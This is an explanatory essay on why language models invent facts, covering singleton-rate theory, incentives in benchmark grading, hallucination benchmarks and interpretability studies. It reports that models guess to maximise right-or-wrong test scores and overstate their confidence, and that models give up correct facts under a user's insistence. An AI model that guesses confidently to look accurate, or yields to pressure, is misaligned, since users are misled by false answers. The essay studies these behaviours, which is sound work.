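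Imagine that a model is trained on 100 birthday statements. Fifty give Einstein's birthday, 30 give Curie's, and the other 20 each give the birthday of a different private person. We can estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new by treating each of the 100 in turn as if it had come last. In 20 of those cases, the last statement is about someone who does not appear in the other 99, so the estimate is 20%. Alan Turing devised this estimator, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

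A calibrated model writes about people missing from its training text roughly as often as the source does, or about 20% of the time. It has no information about their dates, so the dates it gives will nearly always be wrong. The facts that appeared once matter because their number indicates how many facts the training text left out. They are not the errors, and the model may have memorised all 20.

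In Kalai and colleagues' version, which allows for questions and refusals, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. The smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question is m, which is 364 for birthdays.

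Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is approximate because correction terms lower the bound. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can reach an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the guaranteed minimum could not be much higher than that rate.

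The pattern fits models' rare errors about the capitals of countries, facts that the training text repeats constantly. It fits invented book and article references less well. Publications usually appear in several places, such as authors' web pages and other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem sets only a minimum error rate, and they suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate does not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

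Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations where they controlled how often each fact appeared. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, and this halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Both results agree with the theory, although a controlled simulation is far simpler than training on the web.

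### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, which reduces hallucination. Vempala sees no reason in principle why this couldn't bring the rate to zero. The second half of the argument is about why it hasn't.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a random guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore tend to outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is uncertain.

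A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is q, its average score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) leaves q − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when q is greater than t. For the model that is 30% sure, the choice works out as follows:

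| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

Penalties of this kind are an old idea, and the American SAT once had them. Kalai and colleagues add that testers should state the penalty in the question itself, and do so in the tests that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used AI graders with a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an unhelpful "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

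Two OpenAI models illustrate the incentive. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. But when both models were told that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on the ordinary test because it declined to answer more often.

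They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who cared about the usual leaderboards would have reason to reject it. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the remedy raised every model's score (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30). When the stated penalty was zero, the researchers had the models choose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, and this also helped.

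Guessing maximises the score on a right-or-wrong test, but the evidence that such tests cause models to hallucinate is more indirect. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods, but they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it would invent less. Even when told that errors would lose three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy and would have done better by never answering. A model that overestimates its chance of being right can still guess too often whenever errors carry a penalty. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

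### Which conclusions depend on which assumptions

The theorem's most important assumption is that the model is calibrated to its training text. Without calibration, there may be no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense. Developers' later training also makes models less calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore explains why pretraining leaves models with a tendency to invent facts, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

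Losing calibration does not by itself stop a model from inventing facts, however. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) re-examine a theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024), which assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every statement outside the training text is equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava say a model innovates if it gives some probability to statements outside its training text. They prove that, under these assumptions, any model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not, because nearly all new statements are false and the model has no way to pick out the true ones. One version of the 2024 bound weakened as the training text grew, which left some hope that enough data would cure the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not weaken in this way, so more text alone won't help a model that keeps saying new things.

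The theory also needs a finite set of plausible answers, because a tester can't draw from an infinite set of errors with equal probability. But the set can be too small for the main bound to be useful. A true-or-false question has one valid answer and one error, so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is 1 and the bound becomes uninformative (a separate theorem covers multiple choice). In open-ended writing, such as a biography, the theory counts the whole text as a single error whether it contains one falsehood or twenty.

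Retrieval, meaning the use of a search engine or database, removes the singleton floor. That floor applies only when a model relies entirely on its training text and can't, for example, look up an obituary. The grading argument still applies, because a search sometimes finds nothing, and a right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing in those cases.

Dropping the assumption of error-free training text only strengthens the conclusion, since a model can then copy falsehoods as well as invent them.

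### New statements that are true

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is harder to defend. In the 2024 framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training text might contain. Das and Srivastava point out that a model trained only on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that isn't in Wikipedia. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that this makes discovery essentially impossible, although language models have contributed to new results in mathematics.

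Their alternative adds a frontier, a limited set of new statements that existing knowledge makes plausible but does not prove or rule out. If the statements a model picks from the frontier have an average probability γ of being true, it produces γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood at γ = 0.5, and one discovery for every nine falsehoods at γ = 0.1.

To test this, they trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. The right answers had appeared only after the models' training data ended. In two families of models, training sets in which more facts appeared exactly once led to more correct proposals, though the effect weakened when repeated training on the same examples made the models less calibrated. Having more facts that appear only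 once also predicts more invented birthdays, so a developer who removed rare facts from the training text to reduce hallucination might also make the model worse at scientific discovery.

The trade-off is less severe than it looks, because a model that presents a guess as a guess is not hallucinating in the ordinary sense, even if the guess is wrong. Similarly, a chemist who proposes a formula to test is not claiming that it works.

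### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue more broadly, and on different grounds, that no design, training method or amount of data can eliminate hallucination. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f that a computer can calculate. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one question.

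The proof is a diagonal argument, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It applies to any class of models that a program can list, such as all those whose running time stays within a polynomial of the input's length. Let h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on be the models at every stage of their training, and let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the possible questions. Let the correct answer to s₀ be a string other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ a string other than h₁'s, and so on. A computer can calculate these correct answers by running each model and choosing a different string. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question sᵢ instead differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

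In their proof, Xu and colleagues define the truth as a function f, constructed so that the models fail. This gives no reason to think that birthdays or court cases behave like f. They do name some real tasks that models can't do, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. The list has 2ⁿ entries, so a model limited to polynomial time can't finish it when n is large, but it could still reply that the list is too long.

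The argument falls short of its title when a model can abstain. The formal definition counts any output other than f's as a hallucination, which would usually include "I don't know". In the ordinary sense, a model that declines to answer has not stated a falsehood, and Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They reply that a model that answers even one question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. That is true, but it only means that the model is fallible. The theorem shows that no model can answer every question correctly. Concluding that models must invent facts also requires assuming that they have to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the company's own research, similarly argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is avoidable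 because a model can abstain.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) raises another objection, that the questions a model gets wrong can be infinite in number but still extremely rare in practice. For instance, they might all be longer than anything a person will ever type. Similarly, computers are useful even though there are infinitely many functions that no computer can calculate.

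Whether errors are unavoidable also depends on what the model has to do. In a line of theory that began in 2024, an algorithm sees more and more examples from an unknown language, defined as a set of strings, and has to produce new strings that belong to it. The algorithm chooses which strings to produce, so it never has to answer a particular question. For any countable collection of possible languages, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that for some larger collections, no algorithm is guaranteed to stop making errors, but some algorithm can make them so rarely that their share of the output approaches zero.

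### Counting, calculation and other people

The inequality between writing and sorting holds for errors of any kind, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to some unrelated to missing facts. One source of these errors is a model unsuited to the task. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It has to give "her mind" the same probability in both cases, so if the two openings are equally common and the only endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

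Letter counting is a more recent case. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Language models receive text in tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one. Neither model lacked a fact, and writing out the steps overcame the difficulty. Some questions are also too hard to compute. For example, a model that can't break a secure code will give wrong decryptions if it has to answer.

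Faulty derivations count as errors here, so the framework covers some false reasoning. But it classifies only the finished text, not how the model arrived at it. If a model takes its answer from a hint and then writes a sound derivation, the text counts as valid, even though the model didn't reach its answer that way.

Kalai and colleagues also didn't build the theory for social inference. In the story about Priya's keys, the sentence that has her looking in Sam's coat is an error, but the inequality covers it only because it covers every error. It doesn't explain why a model would fail to recognise that sentence as wrong. The singleton rate can't explain this either, because the story contains everything needed for the right answer. The theory doesn't cover some social misjudgments at all. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about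 mobile phones. Whether that answer is a mistake depends on what the user meant, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't account for it.

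## How often do current models invent facts, and can they tell?

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, counts a model's false answers separately from its admissions of ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that only an expert should be able to answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search engine or other tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

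Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, the two main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, answered partly right or declined to answer. It leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. The test also has an overall score, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), where c, p and i count the correct, partly correct and incorrect answers and a counts the abstentions. In this score, each wrong answer cancels a right one.

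Suppose two models each get 500 of 1,000 questions right. One usually declines when it doesn't know the answer, and the other usually guesses:

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong | 50 | 400 |
| Declined | 450 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 80% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 9% | 44% |
| Overall score | 45 | 10 |

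These models would tie on an ordinary leaderboard. Jackson and colleagues found a real but less extreme example. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at high effort, a setting that lets the model reason at length before answering) both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. On 6,000 questions, that is roughly 600 more false answers from GPT-5.

### The figures for autumn 2026

In the original test, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrects faulty ones and adds new ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes most models' lower scores on the new set to the removal of easy questions. Even so, the best score that autumn was 54. Memorised answers probably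 don't explain much of this progress, since models scored almost the same on published questions as on private ones.

The next table combines that page with Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "High" and "max" are effort settings, and entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and effort, version 1.1 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Overall score |
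|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 70% | about 22% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the list, yet it gave about ten times as many wrong answers as Argon, whose accuracy was far lower. Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 50% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, all at max effort.

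Press reports on Gemini 4 Carbon differ from these figures. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a rate of 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis gives 11%. The lower number may be for Argon, whose rate is 4%. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Artificial Analysis ranks it second to Argon.

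Much of the difference between models may come from how readily they guess. Leaving partly correct answers aside, Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and Opus 5.5 about 82%. Opus 5.5's share of right answers was about 7 percentage points higher, and its share of wrong answers about 13 points higher. If the extra answers were all to questions that Carbon did not answer, Opus 5.5 got a little over a third of them right. This is only a rough picture because the models' knowledge differs, but it is what we would expect if both could rank their answers by confidence and Opus 5.5 gave more of its low-confidence ones. With one point lost per error, extra answers at that accuracy would have lowered its score.

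The choice of penalty can also reverse a ranking. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported nearly equal scores on the older question set for Argon (42) and GPT-6 Astra at max effort (43). Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, while Astra had 63% and 51%. With no penalty for errors, Astra would lead by 13 points. With a penalty of three points per error, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6. These numbers favor Astra for drafting quiz questions, where an error does little harm, and Argon for checking a drug dose, where an error could do a lot.

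Artificial Analysis now includes both measures in its main ranking of models, with accuracy making up 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination 5%. This is part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for when they argued that grading rewards guessing. The rates still don't predict how often a chatbot misleads its users, who mostly ask easier questions and often have search switched on.

### Search, follow-up questions and repeated asking

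*HalluHard* (2026), by Fan, Delsad and colleagues, is closer to professional use. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and coding, each with follow-up questions. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A checking program then searches the web, opens the sources, including full papers, and judges whether they support what the model wrote.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the strongest system that Fan and colleagues tested, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Without search, the rate was about twice as high. Search reduces citations of nonexistent sources more than it reduces misreporting of real ones. For example, a model with a search engine can find a real judgment and then attribute to it a rule that the court never stated. Errors also carried over from one turn to the next, because a model's earlier answers are part of the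 text it continues.

These rates aren't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, because HalluHard measures whether a source supports a claim, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts against the model. The 30% is also a poor estimate for late 2026, since Opus 4.5 is about a year old and several releases behind. Search reduces invented facts without eliminating them, and this finding is more likely to hold for newer models. It is also what we would expect if some errors don't come from missing information.

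In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether leading chatbots answer consistently by asking them the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were reliable, and that no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old figures or policies as current, or applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. In a handful of cases a model's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer at all.

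If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, a missing fact probably isn't the whole explanation. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, weighted by probability, so a model that gives a right and a wrong answer similar probabilities will switch between them. But the developer may also have updated the model overnight, or its search engine may have found a different page. Questioning the chatbot every day can't show which of these happened. Many of the errors that Full Fact describes were outdated benefit rates, which weren't invented because they had once been correct.

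### How a network marks a name as familiar

Argon's low hallucination rate suggests that something inside a model can distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a signal in small open models, mainly from Google's Gemma 2 family, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). As a network processes a token, its activity at each stage is a long list of numbers, x. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are simpler networks that learn to rebuild x from a large stock of patterns while using only a few at a time:

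x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern, which is usually zero. Researchers call the patterns features and identify them by the kinds of text that activate them.

Ferrando and colleagues sorted the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs into known and unknown, based on whether the model could correctly state facts about them. Some of the model's features were active on known names, and others on unknown ones. The same features worked across all four kinds of name, so they seem to respond to familiarity in general rather than to something narrower, such as fame in basketball.

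To test whether the features affect what a model writes, the researchers used steering, which here meant adding a multiple of one pattern to x as the model ran. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline to answer questions about people it had learned about, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about people it hadn't. Unknown-name features also disrupted the parts of the network that normally fetch facts about a name and carry them to the place where the answer begins.

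The researchers found the features in the model after pretraining alone, but steering with them changed when the chat version refused to answer. Pretraining apparently produces a signal of familiarity because it helps the model predict text about famous people differently from text about obscure ones. Later training then seems to connect that signal to saying "I don't know". A pretrained model can therefore hold information about the limits of its knowledge but make little use of it.

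Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For questions about people, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. If the name is familiar, other features suppress this group and the model answers. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. Asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, it answers that it doesn't know, because the default features stay active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

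A partly familiar name can have the same effect without any outside interference. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Their explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model gave the most plausible title from his field even though it could not produce a correct one. When the researchers weakened the features for a known answer, the model declined to answer.

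This arrangement is weak because a model can recognize a name without knowing the particular fact a question asks for. Marie Curie's name is very familiar, so a model that relied on familiarity alone would name her dentist as readily as it would state how many Nobel Prizes she won. Models should therefore invent more answers to hard questions about well-known subjects than to questions about subjects they don't recognize. AA-Omniscience contains many hard questions about well-known subjects, which might be one reason why models with broad knowledge can have high hallucination rates on it.

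This explanation rests on a few detailed case studies. Anthropic's method follows only part of a model's computation, and the model studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from 2024. The steering experiments are good evidence that familiarity affects refusal in these models, but they don't show what share of ordinary invented facts begin with a half-familiar name. Models may also judge their certainty in other ways, and a reasoning model can check a doubtful answer in its chain of thought before giving it. Other researchers have tried to trace hallucination to individual neurons.

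### Invented authors and the rarity of a paper

In November 2026, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues examined familiarity on a larger scale in *Dreaming Up Authors*. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. They used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in training text. The error for each reply was the number of false names plus the number of missed authors, divided by the number of different names across the real and generated lists. If a paper has three authors and the model gives one of them plus two false names, the error is (2 + 2)/5, or 80%.

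For papers with at most two citations, the average error was above 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it fell to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The odds of error fell by about a third with each doubling of citations, even after controlling for a paper's field, age, title length and number of authors. These models are now old, and newer ones invent far fewer citations, but the higher error on rarely cited papers is still evidence about the cause.

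The study by Zhong and colleagues also helps with a problem in Kalai and colleagues' theory. The theory ties invented facts to the number of facts that appear only once in training text. This seemed a poor explanation for false references, because most publications appear in several places online. But when Zhong and colleagues searched two large open collections of training text for titles together with first authors' names, they found almost no matches for the least cited papers. Such papers may be much rarer in training text than their presence in library databases suggests. The search missed entries with slightly different punctuation or capitalization, so the true counts are somewhat higher.

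The prompt required a list of names and gave the models no way to decline. The results therefore measure recall when a model has to answer, and are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would name false authors if it could decline. Having to answer may also be why error fell steadily as papers became better known. If the models had been free to abstain, the account of half-familiar names would predict few inventions for unknown papers, more for vaguely familiar ones, and fewer again for famous ones.

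Zhong and colleagues then examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, just before the models wrote the first name in their answer. A simple statistical model using this activity accounted for about 60% of the variation in papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% using the title alone. The activity therefore reflected roughly how well known a paper was before the models began to answer.

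The researchers estimated that this signal accounted for 67.3% of the association between citations and error in Qwen3-32B and 51.9% in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Comparing the association before and after allowing for the signal doesn't by itself establish a cause, since the signal might only accompany the real one. The researchers therefore suppressed the signal directly. Errors on papers that the model otherwise got right increased, and by more than when they disturbed its activity by the same amount in random directions. So the signal probably influences recall somewhat, although it doesn't account for a third to a half of the association.

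The signal resembles a graded version of Ferrando and colleagues' features for known and unknown names. But the test required an answer, so the signal could not control whether the model refused. A network could use the same information to retrieve a fact and to decide whether to answer. Poor recall and poor decisions about when to abstain would then be partly connected.

### Facts that a model holds but does not state

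A model that invents an answer may still be able to recognize the right one. Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same papers with multiple-choice questions, each offering the true author list and three lists from other papers in the same field. On papers with at most two citations, for which it had recalled almost no authors, GPT-4o scored 79% after a correction for guessing. The score barely changed when each false list was the true list with one author replaced. It fell when the replacement was a real collaborator of the first author, but stayed far above chance.

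Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of these errors are failures of retrieval. That may be too strong for the rarest papers, because a model can choose the right list by associating certain surnames with a subject, even if it could never have recalled the names. The drop with real collaborators suggests that GPT-4o sometimes relied on such associations. The test shows that the network holds some information about the authors, but possibly much less than the full list.

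*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares the knowledge a model holds with what it states more exactly. For each question, the researchers collected many right and wrong answers and paired each right one with each wrong one. They defined knowledge, K, as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. For example, 2 right answers and 50 wrong ones make 100 pairs, and if the right answer ranks higher in 90 of them, K is 0.9.

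The researchers scored the answers in two ways. External scoring uses the model's observable output, such as the probability it gives to each answer. Internal scoring uses a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the network's internal activity. If K is higher with the internal score, the model holds knowledge that it doesn't express. Across three open models, K averaged 40% higher with the internal score. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

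A probe can overstate what a model knows if the probe has learned general signs of a correct answer, such as its usual length or form. Gekhman and colleagues also tested small models on short factual questions, and a model may not be able to use an answer that a probe can recognise. But the 1,000 failed attempts rule out bad luck. They also show that asking a model several times and choosing the best reply won't always work, because the right answer may never appear.

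The rest of a conversation can also stop a model from stating a fact that it otherwise states correctly. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) began with facts that a model stated correctly in response to two different wordings of a question. A simulated user then insisted on a false answer until the model accepted it. From that point, the conversation branched into several versions, which all ended with the same question and an instruction to ignore earlier claims.

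They analysed 46 such cases with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. It gave the right answer in 16 with the whole conversation as input, and in 42 when the researchers replaced the history with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The network had not changed, so it had held those facts all along. User pressure is not the whole explanation, though. In an earlier run, the model gave only 23 right answers out of 46 when the history still contained its own correct answer but no pressure.

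The result also depends heavily on the model. The differences were too small to be statistically reliable for the Qwen and DeepSeek models that Dutta and colleagues tested in the same way. Models that failed to give the right answer also didn't always give a false one. Of 126 replies from five models given the full conversation, 68 were right, 20 repeated the falsehood, and 36 declined or hedged.

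### Missing facts, failed access and failed abstention

A false statement in place of an "I don't know" needs two things to go wrong. The model fails to produce the right answer, and then it answers anyway. The measures in AA-Omniscience separate these steps exactly:

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Claude Fable 5.1 failed to produce the right answer to 32% of questions and invented one in about 70% of those cases, or about 22% of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon failed more often, on 52% of questions, but it nearly always abstained when it did. It invented an answer in only 4% of those cases, or about 2% of all questions. Teaching Argon more facts would therefore reduce its inventions only slightly. Fable 5.1 could avoid most of its inventions by abstaining, but it would also lose some correct answers.

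Each of the two steps can fail for more than one reason. A model may never have learned the answer, in which case it needs a source of new information. Or it may have learned the answer but fail to recall it, as Llama 3.2 3B did after accepting a false correction, and then a new conversation may be enough. AA-Omniscience counts both cases as questions not answered correctly. A multiple-choice version could help to separate them, although recognising an answer requires less than recalling it.

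A model may answer when it should decline because it overestimates how likely it is to be right, or because training rewarded guessing even when its internal signals are accurate. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered too often even when told the penalty for errors, so poor estimates of their own accuracy probably contribute. Failures of recall and of the decision to answer can also combine, as in the Karpathy example, where the model may well have stored the title of one of his papers but neither retrieved it nor declined to answer.

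These distinctions narrow the search for a cause that invented facts might share with the other failures. Missing facts can't explain the mistake about Priya's keys, but failed access could, if the model fails to retrieve the sentence that says Priya was out of the room. The mistake could also come from a tendency to give the most plausible continuation when the model hasn't worked out the answer.

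## What goes wrong when a model reasons falsely?

In the autumn of 2026, language models proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so their false reasoning can't come from a general inability to reason. One of these conjectures, VP ≠ VNP, compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids both are sums of many products, and the only difference is that some of the determinant's products have minus signs. Computing the determinant of an n × n grid takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Computer scientists had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent needs far more.

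*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals exp(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

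Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, also used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. In October, OpenAI had released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate the best solution to many problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) notes that some of these results have Lean certificates, and that hardly anyone had yet understood the proofs.

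A checker verifies only the finished proof. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof. With 10,000 independent attempts and a perfect checker, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or 99.995%. Real systems don't make independent attempts, but they do work on a large scale. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars, for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. A system like this can be reliable even if many of its chains of reasoning fail.

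Some results did not depend on a checker. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, in one attempt. Asked in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* whether the proof checker Lean had helped, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. Models can therefore write long, original and valid arguments unaided, so false reasoning must come from something narrower that affects only some problems.

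### Three kinds of failure

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts published failures into three kinds. Fundamental failures come from how models are designed or trained and appear in many tasks. Limitations belong to a particular domain, such as physics problems. Robustness failures occur when a model solves a problem but fails on a version that differs only in some irrelevant way, such as the order of the premises.

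These kinds overlap. Song and colleagues, for example, class biases in judgment as fundamental failures but say they also appear as robustness failures. The classification is based on how widely a failure occurs and how testers notice it, so two failures of the same kind may have different causes.

It is also hard to show that a failure is fundamental. Song and colleagues attribute miscounting mainly to the models' design, including how they split text into tokens, and write that robust counting remains elusive. But in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 published experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and found that errors in counting letters had largely disappeared from the newer models. The design may still make counting hard, but models can work around it, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Much of the survey's evidence comes from models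 of 2023 to 2025, so each failure it reports needs checking against later models.

### When the conclusion is believable

People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, even when asked whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Psychologists call this belief bias, or more generally a content effect. For example, people tend to accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because needing water doesn't make something a flower. People tend to reject the argument "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." This argument is valid, and its conclusion is false only because its first premise is false.

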